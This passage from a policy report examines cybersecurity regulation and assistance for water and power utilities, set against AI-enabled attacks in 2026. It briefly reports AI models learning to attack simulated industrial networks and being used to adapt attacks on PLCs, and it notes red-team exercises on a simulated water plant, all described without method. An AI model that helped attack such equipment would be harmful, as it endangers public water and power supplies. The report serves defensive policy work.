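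Large utilities complain instead about overlapping reporting rules. *CIRCIA Harmonization*, a blog post by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, points out that a single incident can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own definition and deadline. Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) quotes National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as saying that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the new rules to existing ones. It won't be clear whether that has worked until the government publishes the text.

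### Britain's bill

The United Kingdom's Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations 2018 cover digital and physical threats together. According to the government's *Summary of the Bill*, updated in June 2026, operators must manage hacking, break-ins, power cuts, equipment failure and human error as far as these affect the computers behind an essential service. At a water company, those computers include pump controls. The law therefore covers an intruder who smashes a PLC, but it may not cover one who blows up a pipe.

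Twelve regulators enforce the rules, each for its own sector or part of the country. This lets people who understand turbines supervise power companies. It has also produced uneven results, which the government admits have left some sectors more vulnerable.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend the regulations to data centres, companies that manage other companies' IT, and firms that control large numbers of smart appliances, such as car chargers. Regulators could also designate critical suppliers. The government's example is a company that provided pathology services to hospitals. A cyberattack on it in June 2024 led to more than 11,000 postponed appointments and procedures and contributed to a patient's death. A company that supplied the same optimiser to many water utilities might qualify for designation.

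Operators now have to report an incident only once it has significantly disrupted a service. The bill would also cover attacks that could do so later, and would require a first notice within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. If the pumping station's operator found an intruder changing set points, it would then have to report the intrusion even if no water had yet been lost.

The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the bill was due back in the Lords on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Even after it passes, the new reporting duties will not take effect until after a consultation and further regulations. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government tabled an AI amendment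 on 19 October to learn how AI security incidents occur and prevent repeats, and that its detailed rules will also come later.

A House of Lords committee considers the bill too weak. The committee wants ministers to widen the scope of regulation and ensure that regulators have the resources to enforce it, according to *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026). The generator that a cyberattack shut down in July illustrates the question of scope. The 2018 regulations generally cover electricity generators in Great Britain with a capacity of at least two gigawatts, including the capacity of affiliated companies, so a small plant may have had no duties under them.

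### Australia's combined approach

In Australia, one law covers the whole site. Under the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 and its later amendments, operators in the main utility sectors need a written risk management programme for four kinds of hazard:

- attacks on computers and data
- employees and contractors who could misuse their access
- failures or interference in the supply chain
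- break-ins, sabotage and natural disasters

A single programme would cover a pumping station's fence, badge system, optimiser and flood risk. The board must approve an annual report on the programme, and since 2024 the regulator has been able to order changes to a programme that is seriously deficient. The government can also direct an operator's response to a serious incident and, as a last resort, intervene directly.

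The Act requires someone to consider how a door alarm and a suspicious login might be connected, but it does not require guards and cybersecurity staff to share an office. It also leaves a gap in incident reporting. Cyberattacks must be reported within 12 hours if they significantly affect a critical service and within 72 hours otherwise, but the Act sets no matching deadline for a purely physical break-in.

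Much of what such laws achieve depends on their size thresholds. Australia's law generally covers power stations in its wholesale market from 30 megawatts, far below the British threshold. It covers only water systems with at least 100,000 connections, so a utility like Braham's would be exempt there too. No published evaluation appears to show that Australian operators have suffered fewer or shorter outages because of the Act.

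### Has regulation worked?

Most of the available evidence measures compliance. Inspectors can check whether a company has changed its passwords, but they can't tell whether the change prevented an attack.

Inspections of water systems have found poor compliance. In May 2024 the EPA said that more than 70% of the systems it had inspected since September 2023 had violated the duty to assess risks and plan for emergencies. Some still used default passwords. The inspected systems were not a random sample, so the national rate could be lower. But the duty is not demanding, and it had been in force for years.

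The EPA's inspector general then ran an internet scan of 1,062 water systems serving more than 193 million people. Its November 2024 report found critical or high-risk weaknesses at 97 of them, about 9%, serving 26.6 million customers. An external scan can miss an unrecorded modem in a roadside cabinet, and it cannot detect limits in a PLC or a float switch. The results therefore support the view that many utilities had left systems exposed online, but they cannot be used to estimate how many could have lost their water.

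The electricity sector's compliance record looks better. FERC staff audit some companies each year and have repeatedly found that most of their procedures meet the CIP standards. There have also been serious failures. In 2019 NERC announced a $10 million penalty against an unnamed company for 127 violations. The case could show that regulation failed, because the company neglected mandatory rules for years, or that it worked, because without those rules the neglect might have gone undiscovered.

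An operator can also meet a standard without being secure. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded in 2019 that the CIP standards did not fully cover NIST's general cybersecurity advice. Auditors also found that federal agencies had skipped OT security steps they were already required to take.

The British government reviewed its regulations in 2020 and 2022. Both reviews were favourable overall, and the first found that the rules were raising security standards, though unevenly. But the government was reviewing its own policy and had a reason to judge it kindly. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre dealt with 204 nationally significant incidents in the year before September 2025, more than twice as many as the year before. This increase does not show whether the regulations worked, because attackers may have become more active or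 organisations may have reported more, and most of the economy is outside the regulations.

It is tempting to compare American electricity with American water and credit the difference to the CIP standards. The two industries differ in too many other ways:

- **Size.** A typical power company under the CIP standards is much larger than a typical water utility, many of which have only a few staff.
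- **Money.** Power companies can often recover security costs through regulated prices. A town council that raises water bills has to face the same residents at the next election.
- **Exposure.** The attackers of July 2026 looked for particular PLCs on the internet, and small water systems had many of them. Electricity has drawn different attackers, some of them more skilled.

Differences in size alone could produce a large gap between the outage rates of power companies and water utilities. Suppose that regulation has no effect, and that each year attacks cause outages at 5% of small utilities and 1% of large ones. If 80% of power companies are large but only 10% of water utilities are, attacks would cause outages at 1.8% of power companies and 4.6% of water utilities, so electricity would look more than twice as secure.

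Researchers could learn more by comparing similar operators under different rules, such as substations just above and just below the level at which stricter CIP standards apply, or water utilities in different states. New Jersey requires many of its water systems to have a cybersecurity programme. In July 2026 two New Jersey utilities lost remote control of their equipment, and their customers noticed nothing. The rules may have helped, but two cases are far too few to tell, and utilities in states without such rules also coped. Researchers would also have to count outages directly, because utilities that must report incidents will appear to have more of them.

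### The dispute over mandates

The best economic argument for mandates is that an operator bears only part of the cost of an outage. Suppose a secure gateway for the pumping station costs $10,000 a year and removes a 5% annual chance of an outage. The outage would cost the utility $50,000 in repairs and overtime, and cost the town $1 million in closed businesses and other losses. The gateway would therefore prevent an expected loss of $52,500 a year, of which only $2,500 would fall on the utility. A utility that considers only its own costs will not buy the gateway, even if it receives more guidance.

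A publicly owned utility should also care about the town's losses, but its council may find it easier to postpone a gateway that nobody will see than to raise the water bill.

**Cost.** Opponents of mandates have a strong case on small utilities, because much of the expense, such as an audit or a security specialist, is about the same for a small operator as for a large one. A package costing $50,000 a year would cost about $29 per resident in Braham, but 17 cents per person for the nearly 300,000 people who depend on Clayton County's water authority. Crichton and colleagues also found that differences in resources, both between and within sectors, strongly affect how well operators can manage AI risks. A mandate without money or shared staff may therefore be more likely to result in violations than to improve security.

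The cost looks modest at national scale. The British government expects its bill to cost less than £150 million a year and estimates that cyberattacks cost British businesses £14.7 billion a year, so the bill would pay for itself if it prevented about 1% of those losses. This comparison is optimistic, because the losses come from the whole economy and the bill covers only part of it. But the estimate of business losses probably leaves out some of the harm to households when their water supply fails.

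Objections to a regulator's legal authority can defeat even a rule that nearly everyone would consider reasonable. The EPA's policy asked states to look at cybersecurity during inspections they already carried out, yet it lasted only about seven months. A clear law from Congress would hold up better but take a long time. CIRCIA has gone more than four years without a final rule, and Martin reports that the British bill has been in development for more than five. In 2026, AI models went from failing AISI's simulated industrial network to completing it in only months. Detailed technical rules written for today's attacks will probably go out of date, which is a reason for legislators to specify results instead, such as a pump that staff can run without the network.

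Regulation can turn into box-ticking because regulators can check documents more easily than skills, so companies learn to produce documents. American water utilities, for example, only have to certify that they have completed their risk assessments, not submit them. In the SANS surveys of manual fallback, many more organisations had a practised plan than said they were fully capable of running by hand for more than two days, a gap that regulators would miss if they only required a plan.

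The AI Act carries the same risk. A supplier could assess its own optimiser, file complete documentation and sell the product to a utility. The utility's paperwork could also be in order, even though its float switch had been disconnected since the last test, leaving the tank unprotected.

Compliance with some duties is much harder to fake. An inspector can check from an office whether a PLC answers on the internet, and can visit a station and ask the staff to switch off the optimiser and run the pump by hand. Testing the float switch by raising it until it trips takes a few minutes. Tests like these would have caught the exposed PLCs of July 2026 and probably the missing padlock at Buncefield, and they cost a small utility far less than a full audit. They would not find a patient intruder or a poisoned model, so a large power company needs the longer list as well. A town with two water staff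 is likely to benefit more from a short list that somebody checks, because nobody there has time to read a long one.

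## Help for small operators and proposals for new institutions

Even a short list of checks creates work. If an inspector finds that the pumping station's PLC can be reached from the internet, someone has to find the modem, disconnect it and give field staff another way to reach the PLC. A national company can send a specialist, but in a town with two water staff, both may be out repairing a burst main. Attackers can find either operator's PLC just as easily, because an internet scan for one model turns up every exposed unit.

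### The capacity gap

More than 97% of American water, wastewater, electricity and gas utilities, or more than 50,000 organisations, have annual revenue below $100 million, according to Accenture, Dragos and SANS Institute (2026). Many earn far less. A town of 1,700 people that collects $300 a year per resident for water takes in about $510,000, while a utility with $90 million could afford its own security team.

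In 2021 the Water Sector Coordinating Council, through which water utilities deal with the federal government, surveyed about 600 utilities. Roughly 45% spent less than 1% of their budget on OT security. In the example town, 1% of the budget would be $5,100, which would pay a consultant for perhaps three days. The survey is old, and the attacks of July 2026 may have persuaded some town councils to spend more.

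Nobody has a full count of exposed equipment, but in October 2024 Censys, a company that maps the internet, found nearly 400 control screens at American water facilities online, all running the same software. Anyone could have operated 40 of them without a password. Censys told the EPA and the software's maker, and by May 2025 fewer than 6% were still exposed. Small utilities can evidently close such gaps when someone tells them exactly what to fix and the supplier helps.

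AI products add to small utilities' workload. If reviewing a pump optimiser in the way CISA advises takes 40 hours, a utility with two staff would use half of its total working hours for that week. Ten utilities sharing one review would spend four hours each.

### Cuts at CISA

CISA scans operators' internet-facing systems for free and tells them what it finds. In August 2024, 7,791 critical infrastructure organisations used the service. About a third of CISA's roughly 3,400 staff left during 2025. Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) reported in April that the administration had proposed further cuts and that its nominee to run the agency had waited more than a year for Senate confirmation. President Trump chose a new nominee in November.

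The clearest loss for small operators came on 30 September 2025, when CISA stopped funding the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center. The centre had provided free warnings and security services to state and local governments, including publicly owned utilities. It now charges for membership. CISA said at the time that it would continue its own free scanning.

The scanning is largely automatic, so it can probably continue with fewer people. The cuts are more likely to have reduced the help towns get with understanding and fixing the results, which takes staff time. There appear to be no public figures on how many utilities have lost help.

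AI companies now provide some of this help. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) reports that OpenAI is running a pilot with the same Multi-State centre to train state and local defenders to use OpenAI's models.

### Programmes begun since the summer of 2026

| Programme | Money | Who can join | What they get | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
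| Water Watch Center, August | Not published | Water systems | Shared threat information and advice on patches | More than 100 systems have made contact |
| Project Watershed 250, 31 August | No published budget | Water utilities in Texas | Free assessments, help with repairs and new defensive tools | None reported |
| OpenAI's Daybreak aid, September | $1 billion over six months | Utilities, local governments, community banks and others | Model credits, training and technical support | None reported |
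| Anthropic's Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, 8 October | Not published | Companies that protect or equip operators | Claude models, on-site engineers and threat research | Some partners already use Claude to fix flaws |
| Community Cyber Resilience Foundation, 20 October | About $10 million | Up to 500 utilities with revenue below $100 million | Monitoring software, hardware, installation and training | None reported |

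Project Watershed 250 is the White House's main response to the water attacks, although officials had been developing it for months before the attacks. Thirteen companies, including Microsoft, Google and Dragos, provide its services (Sabin, *Trump administration tests cyber and AI tools to secure Texas water systems*, 2026). Texas has more than 7,400 public water systems (Texas Cyber Command, *Texas to Lead Project Watershed 250 Cybersecurity Pilot*, 2026), so the six-month pilot would have to take on about 285 a week to reach them all.

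National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said the aim of a water cybersecurity partnership in Texas was to "find a specific, concrete solution and then scale off of that" (Geller, 2026, *White House sees water cybersecurity partnership in Texas as national blueprint*). The utilities that volunteer for a pilot may be better organised than the rest, so a method that works for them could fail in a town where nobody has time to take part.

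The foundation that Accenture, Dragos and SANS started has about $20,000 for each of its first 500 utilities, including services from the founders themselves. Those 500 are at most 1% of the eligible organisations, and helping all 50,000 at the same cost per organisation would take $1 billion. The foundation involves no government body and sets no time limit on access, according to Greig (2026), in *Tech trio launches $10 million initiative to help under-resourced utilities bolster cybersecurity*. It builds on an earlier scheme in which Dragos gave its software to more than 100 utilities. It would be useful to compare how those utilities and similar ones without it fared during the July attacks, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

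Anthropic's October programme works through partners, so a town cannot apply to it directly. The 11 founding partners are consultancies, security companies and equipment makers, including Booz Allen, Dragos and the PLC manufacturer Rockwell Automation. They will use Anthropic's models and engineers to find and fix flaws in their customers' systems. The programme could help many small operators at once, because when Rockwell fixes a flaw in a PLC, every customer who installs the update gets the fix.

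Installing fixes is still the hard part, and known flaws can stay unpatched for years, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids*. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure*, adds that it is unclear how partners will test fixes without disrupting utilities, or who will pay for the computing. Partners in Anthropic's earlier Project Glasswing found many vulnerabilities, but Anthropic (2026) concedes that this has not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure*, quotes the company as saying that critical infrastructure is "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix".

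The July attacks support that remark, because the attackers did not need a new software flaw. Someone to disconnect the modems would have helped much more than a model that finds flaws in PLC software.

In June, Anthropic also began a programme offering state, local, tribal and territorial governments up to $15 million in credits for using Claude. Smaller governments can apply for up to $100,000 each, according to StateScoop, so the money would cover 150 full awards. Anthropic says it has since given models and technical support to more than half the states. Credits are more useful to a state agency with programmers than to a water department whose staff work mostly in the field.

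The Water Watch Center, which the National Rural Water Association set up after the July attacks, may fit that department better. Greig describes five security monitoring companies that agreed to share information through it. More than 100 systems had contacted the centre by late November, and utilities in 26 states had signed up, according to *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help* (Teale, 2026). This is the only programme in the table with a public count of demand. The count measures interest and does not yet show how many systems have become more secure.

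Public power companies have a separate source of help in the American Public Power Association's accelerator, which assesses both IT and OT with funding from the Department of Energy. S&P Global also reports that an executive order of 2 June directed federal agencies to help local utilities get AI security tools.

### Proposals for national policy

The OT Cyber Coalition's November report makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration for strengthening basic cybersecurity, using AI defences more widely in OT, and improving resilience during disruptions. The basic security and resilience measures would help the pumping station even if it never bought an AI product. AI defences would mainly help operators with staff who can act on the alerts. The coalition's founders include Claroty, Nozomi Networks and other companies that sell OT security, so its members also have the most to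 gain from the recommendations on AI defences.

Geller (2026) reports in *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection* that the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, an industry body that appeared in May 2026, wants to change how the US plans for a major cyber crisis. Two GridEx exercises in a row exposed poor communication between companies and government, which is some evidence that change is needed. But another coordinating body could make communication worse by adding one more organisation to call.

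The American Water Works Association wants Congress to create a body in which utilities would write binding cybersecurity rules under the EPA's supervision, much as NERC writes them for electricity. Bills in 2024 and 2025 would have applied these rules to systems serving at least 3,300 people. Braham would have been exempt, so the proposal would do little for the smallest operators unless it also provides money or shared staff.

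### Regional security teams

A regional team would let several utilities share specialists that none could afford alone. Suppose five people cost $750,000 a year and serve 50 utilities. Each utility pays $15,000 a year for about 180 hours of their time, whereas hiring its own specialist would cost $150,000. The team could check for exposed modems, review AI products once for all 50, and store copies of PLC programs off-site. It would need a control engineer as well as IT specialists.

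The best precedent is the "circuit rider" programme for rural water systems. Since 1980 the US Department of Agriculture has paid for experienced water workers to travel between these systems and help with leaks, treatment and finances. The National Rural Water Association has asked Congress to fund similar travelling specialists for cybersecurity. Texas has set up regional security centres at universities, where students help monitor local governments' networks. The existing schemes show that small public bodies will accept shared help, but not that this help prevents outages.

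Regional teams would struggle if many of their member operators were attacked at once. When more than 30 Minnesota water systems came under attack, five specialists could not have visited them all in a day. Waymo's remote staff had the same problem during the San Francisco blackout, when too many vehicles needed help at once. Regional teams would need agreements to borrow staff from other regions, as water utilities already do after hurricanes.

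### Compulsory manual drills

Legally requiring operators to run equipment by hand would show whether their fallback plans work. In the SANS survey, 40% of respondents did not know whether the plans for their own processes would work. An eight-hour drill twice a year at each of five stations would take 80 hours of staff time, or $4,000 at $50 an hour. A single 48-hour drill at all five would take 240 hours and cost $12,000. A utility with two staff would need outside help for the longer drill, so the rule might let it rehearse one station at a time with borrowed staff.

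Drills carry some risk. A tired person can overflow a tank as easily as a faulty PLC can, so the float switch should stay connected throughout the drill.

American grid rules already require a comparable test. Some power stations can start without outside electricity, which makes them essential after a total blackout, and their owners must test this ability at least every three years. In February 2021, extreme cold brought the Texas grid close to collapse, and many of these stations broke down or ran short of fuel. They had been part of a testing programme, but the owners had learned little from tests in ordinary weather about how the stations would perform in a freeze. For the same reason, some drills at the pumping station should take place at night or without the usual expert.

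### Independent investigation

After an AI-related failure, the operator, the supplier and the AI developer each have a reason to blame someone else. An independent investigator could obtain all their records and publish the cause so that other operators can learn from it. Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology proposed such an agency for AI incidents in 2024, modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board.

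The NTSB has already shown that this can work for a learned system. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators used the car's data to establish that its software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but had never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. They also found that the person supervising the car had been looking at a phone and that Uber had managed safety poorly. Investigators of a flooded road would also depend on the optimiser's log, and a new agency could not recreate a log that the utility had never kept.

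Such an agency need not be large. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, has cost about $14 million a year. Keeping the agency open would be harder. The government formed a Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022, and in January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members while they were examining Chinese break-ins at telecommunications companies. That board was based on an executive order, and one created by Congress would be harder to shut down. However, the administration has also proposed closing the Chemical Safety Board, which exists by law.

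### A duty to warn

AI developers test their models before release, so they may know that a model can attack a certain kind of equipment weeks before operators do. A legal duty to warn operators would give them that time to prepare. OpenAI announced its $1 billion in aid on the day it released GPT-6 Astra, which it had rated "Critical" for cyber risk, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks*. Thirty days' notice before the release would have given a utility time to find its modems.

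CISA's ransomware warnings are the closest precedent with figures. In 2023 the agency sent 1,754 notices to organisations with vulnerable devices on the internet, and 852 of the devices, or 49%, were later patched, protected or taken offline. Some owners might have acted without a notice, but an owner can act on a warning that names the device.

Small operators cannot work out what to fix from a warning about a model's general abilities. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies declared in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Staff at a pumping station could not tell from this whether to replace a PLC, change its password or do nothing.

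Developers would spend little more on testing, but they would need people who understand OT to write useful warnings. The warnings would also have to avoid instructing attackers. One solution is to tell equipment makers and regional teams first, then publish the defensive steps. This would also keep small utilities from receiving too many warnings. If five developers each released four models a year and issued ten warnings with each, operators would receive 200 warnings a year. A regional team could pick out the three that concerned a particular utility's PLCs.

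### When the adviser sells the remedy

Several organisations that have published evidence of the danger also provide the help.

| Organisation | Part in describing the danger | Part in the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Signed the August letter | Provide models and credits |
| Booz Allen | Tested AI models that moved OT equipment | Partner in Anthropic's programme |
| Forescout | Used Claude to adapt an attack on a PLC | Provides services in the Texas pilot |
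| SANS Institute | Surveyed incidents and manual fallback | Trains staff through the foundation |
| Dragos | Publishes threat reports and sponsored the SANS survey | Takes part in the Texas pilot, Anthropic's programme and the foundation |

According to CyberScoop, Accenture announced that it would buy a majority stake in Dragos for $3.25 billion months before the two launched their foundation. Free services may also create paying customers later. The Next Web points out that OpenAI's aid lowers the cost of defence but also installs OpenAI's models inside organisations that run water treatment. That subsidy lasts six months, while the foundation's access is open-ended and therefore less worrying. Even so, a utility that relies on one donated platform may find it hard to leave.

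The warnings do have independent support. Public agencies documented the July attacks, and the UK's AISI, which sells nothing, found the same rapid improvement in AI models. The conflict of interest is more likely to distort the choice of remedy. A software company earns nothing when an operator disconnects a modem or tests a float switch, so it may give these steps less attention than they deserve.

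The companies' best reply is that they know things public agencies do not. Dragos sees attacks inside many customers' plants, and Anthropic can study its strongest models before anyone else. *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes Anthropic's work with Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. The laboratory's researchers used Claude to imitate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant, which took far less time than usual. The account is Anthropic's own, but the arrangement is sensible because the laboratory brought its knowledge of infrastructure and had no product to sell. AISI's tests also show that a government can build some of this expertise itself if it pays for the staff.

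Public agencies can use the companies' knowledge without letting them decide what small utilities need. A regional team or state agency could choose the remedies, starting with simple measures. Utilities could insist on keeping their own data and getting a year's notice before a free service ends. Utilities should also ask who pays if the help causes damage. Anthropic's free scanner for open-source software, for example, sends out reports that no person has checked, and Constantin notes that the company caps its liability at $1,000.

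The new foundation has an unusually good chance to measure its results. If more than 500 utilities apply, the foundation could choose among them by lottery, and a university could scan both groups' systems over the internet a year later. If each group had 500 utilities and the scan found serious weaknesses at 9% of those left out and 4% of those helped, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. The utilities that lost the lottery could receive the same help the following year.
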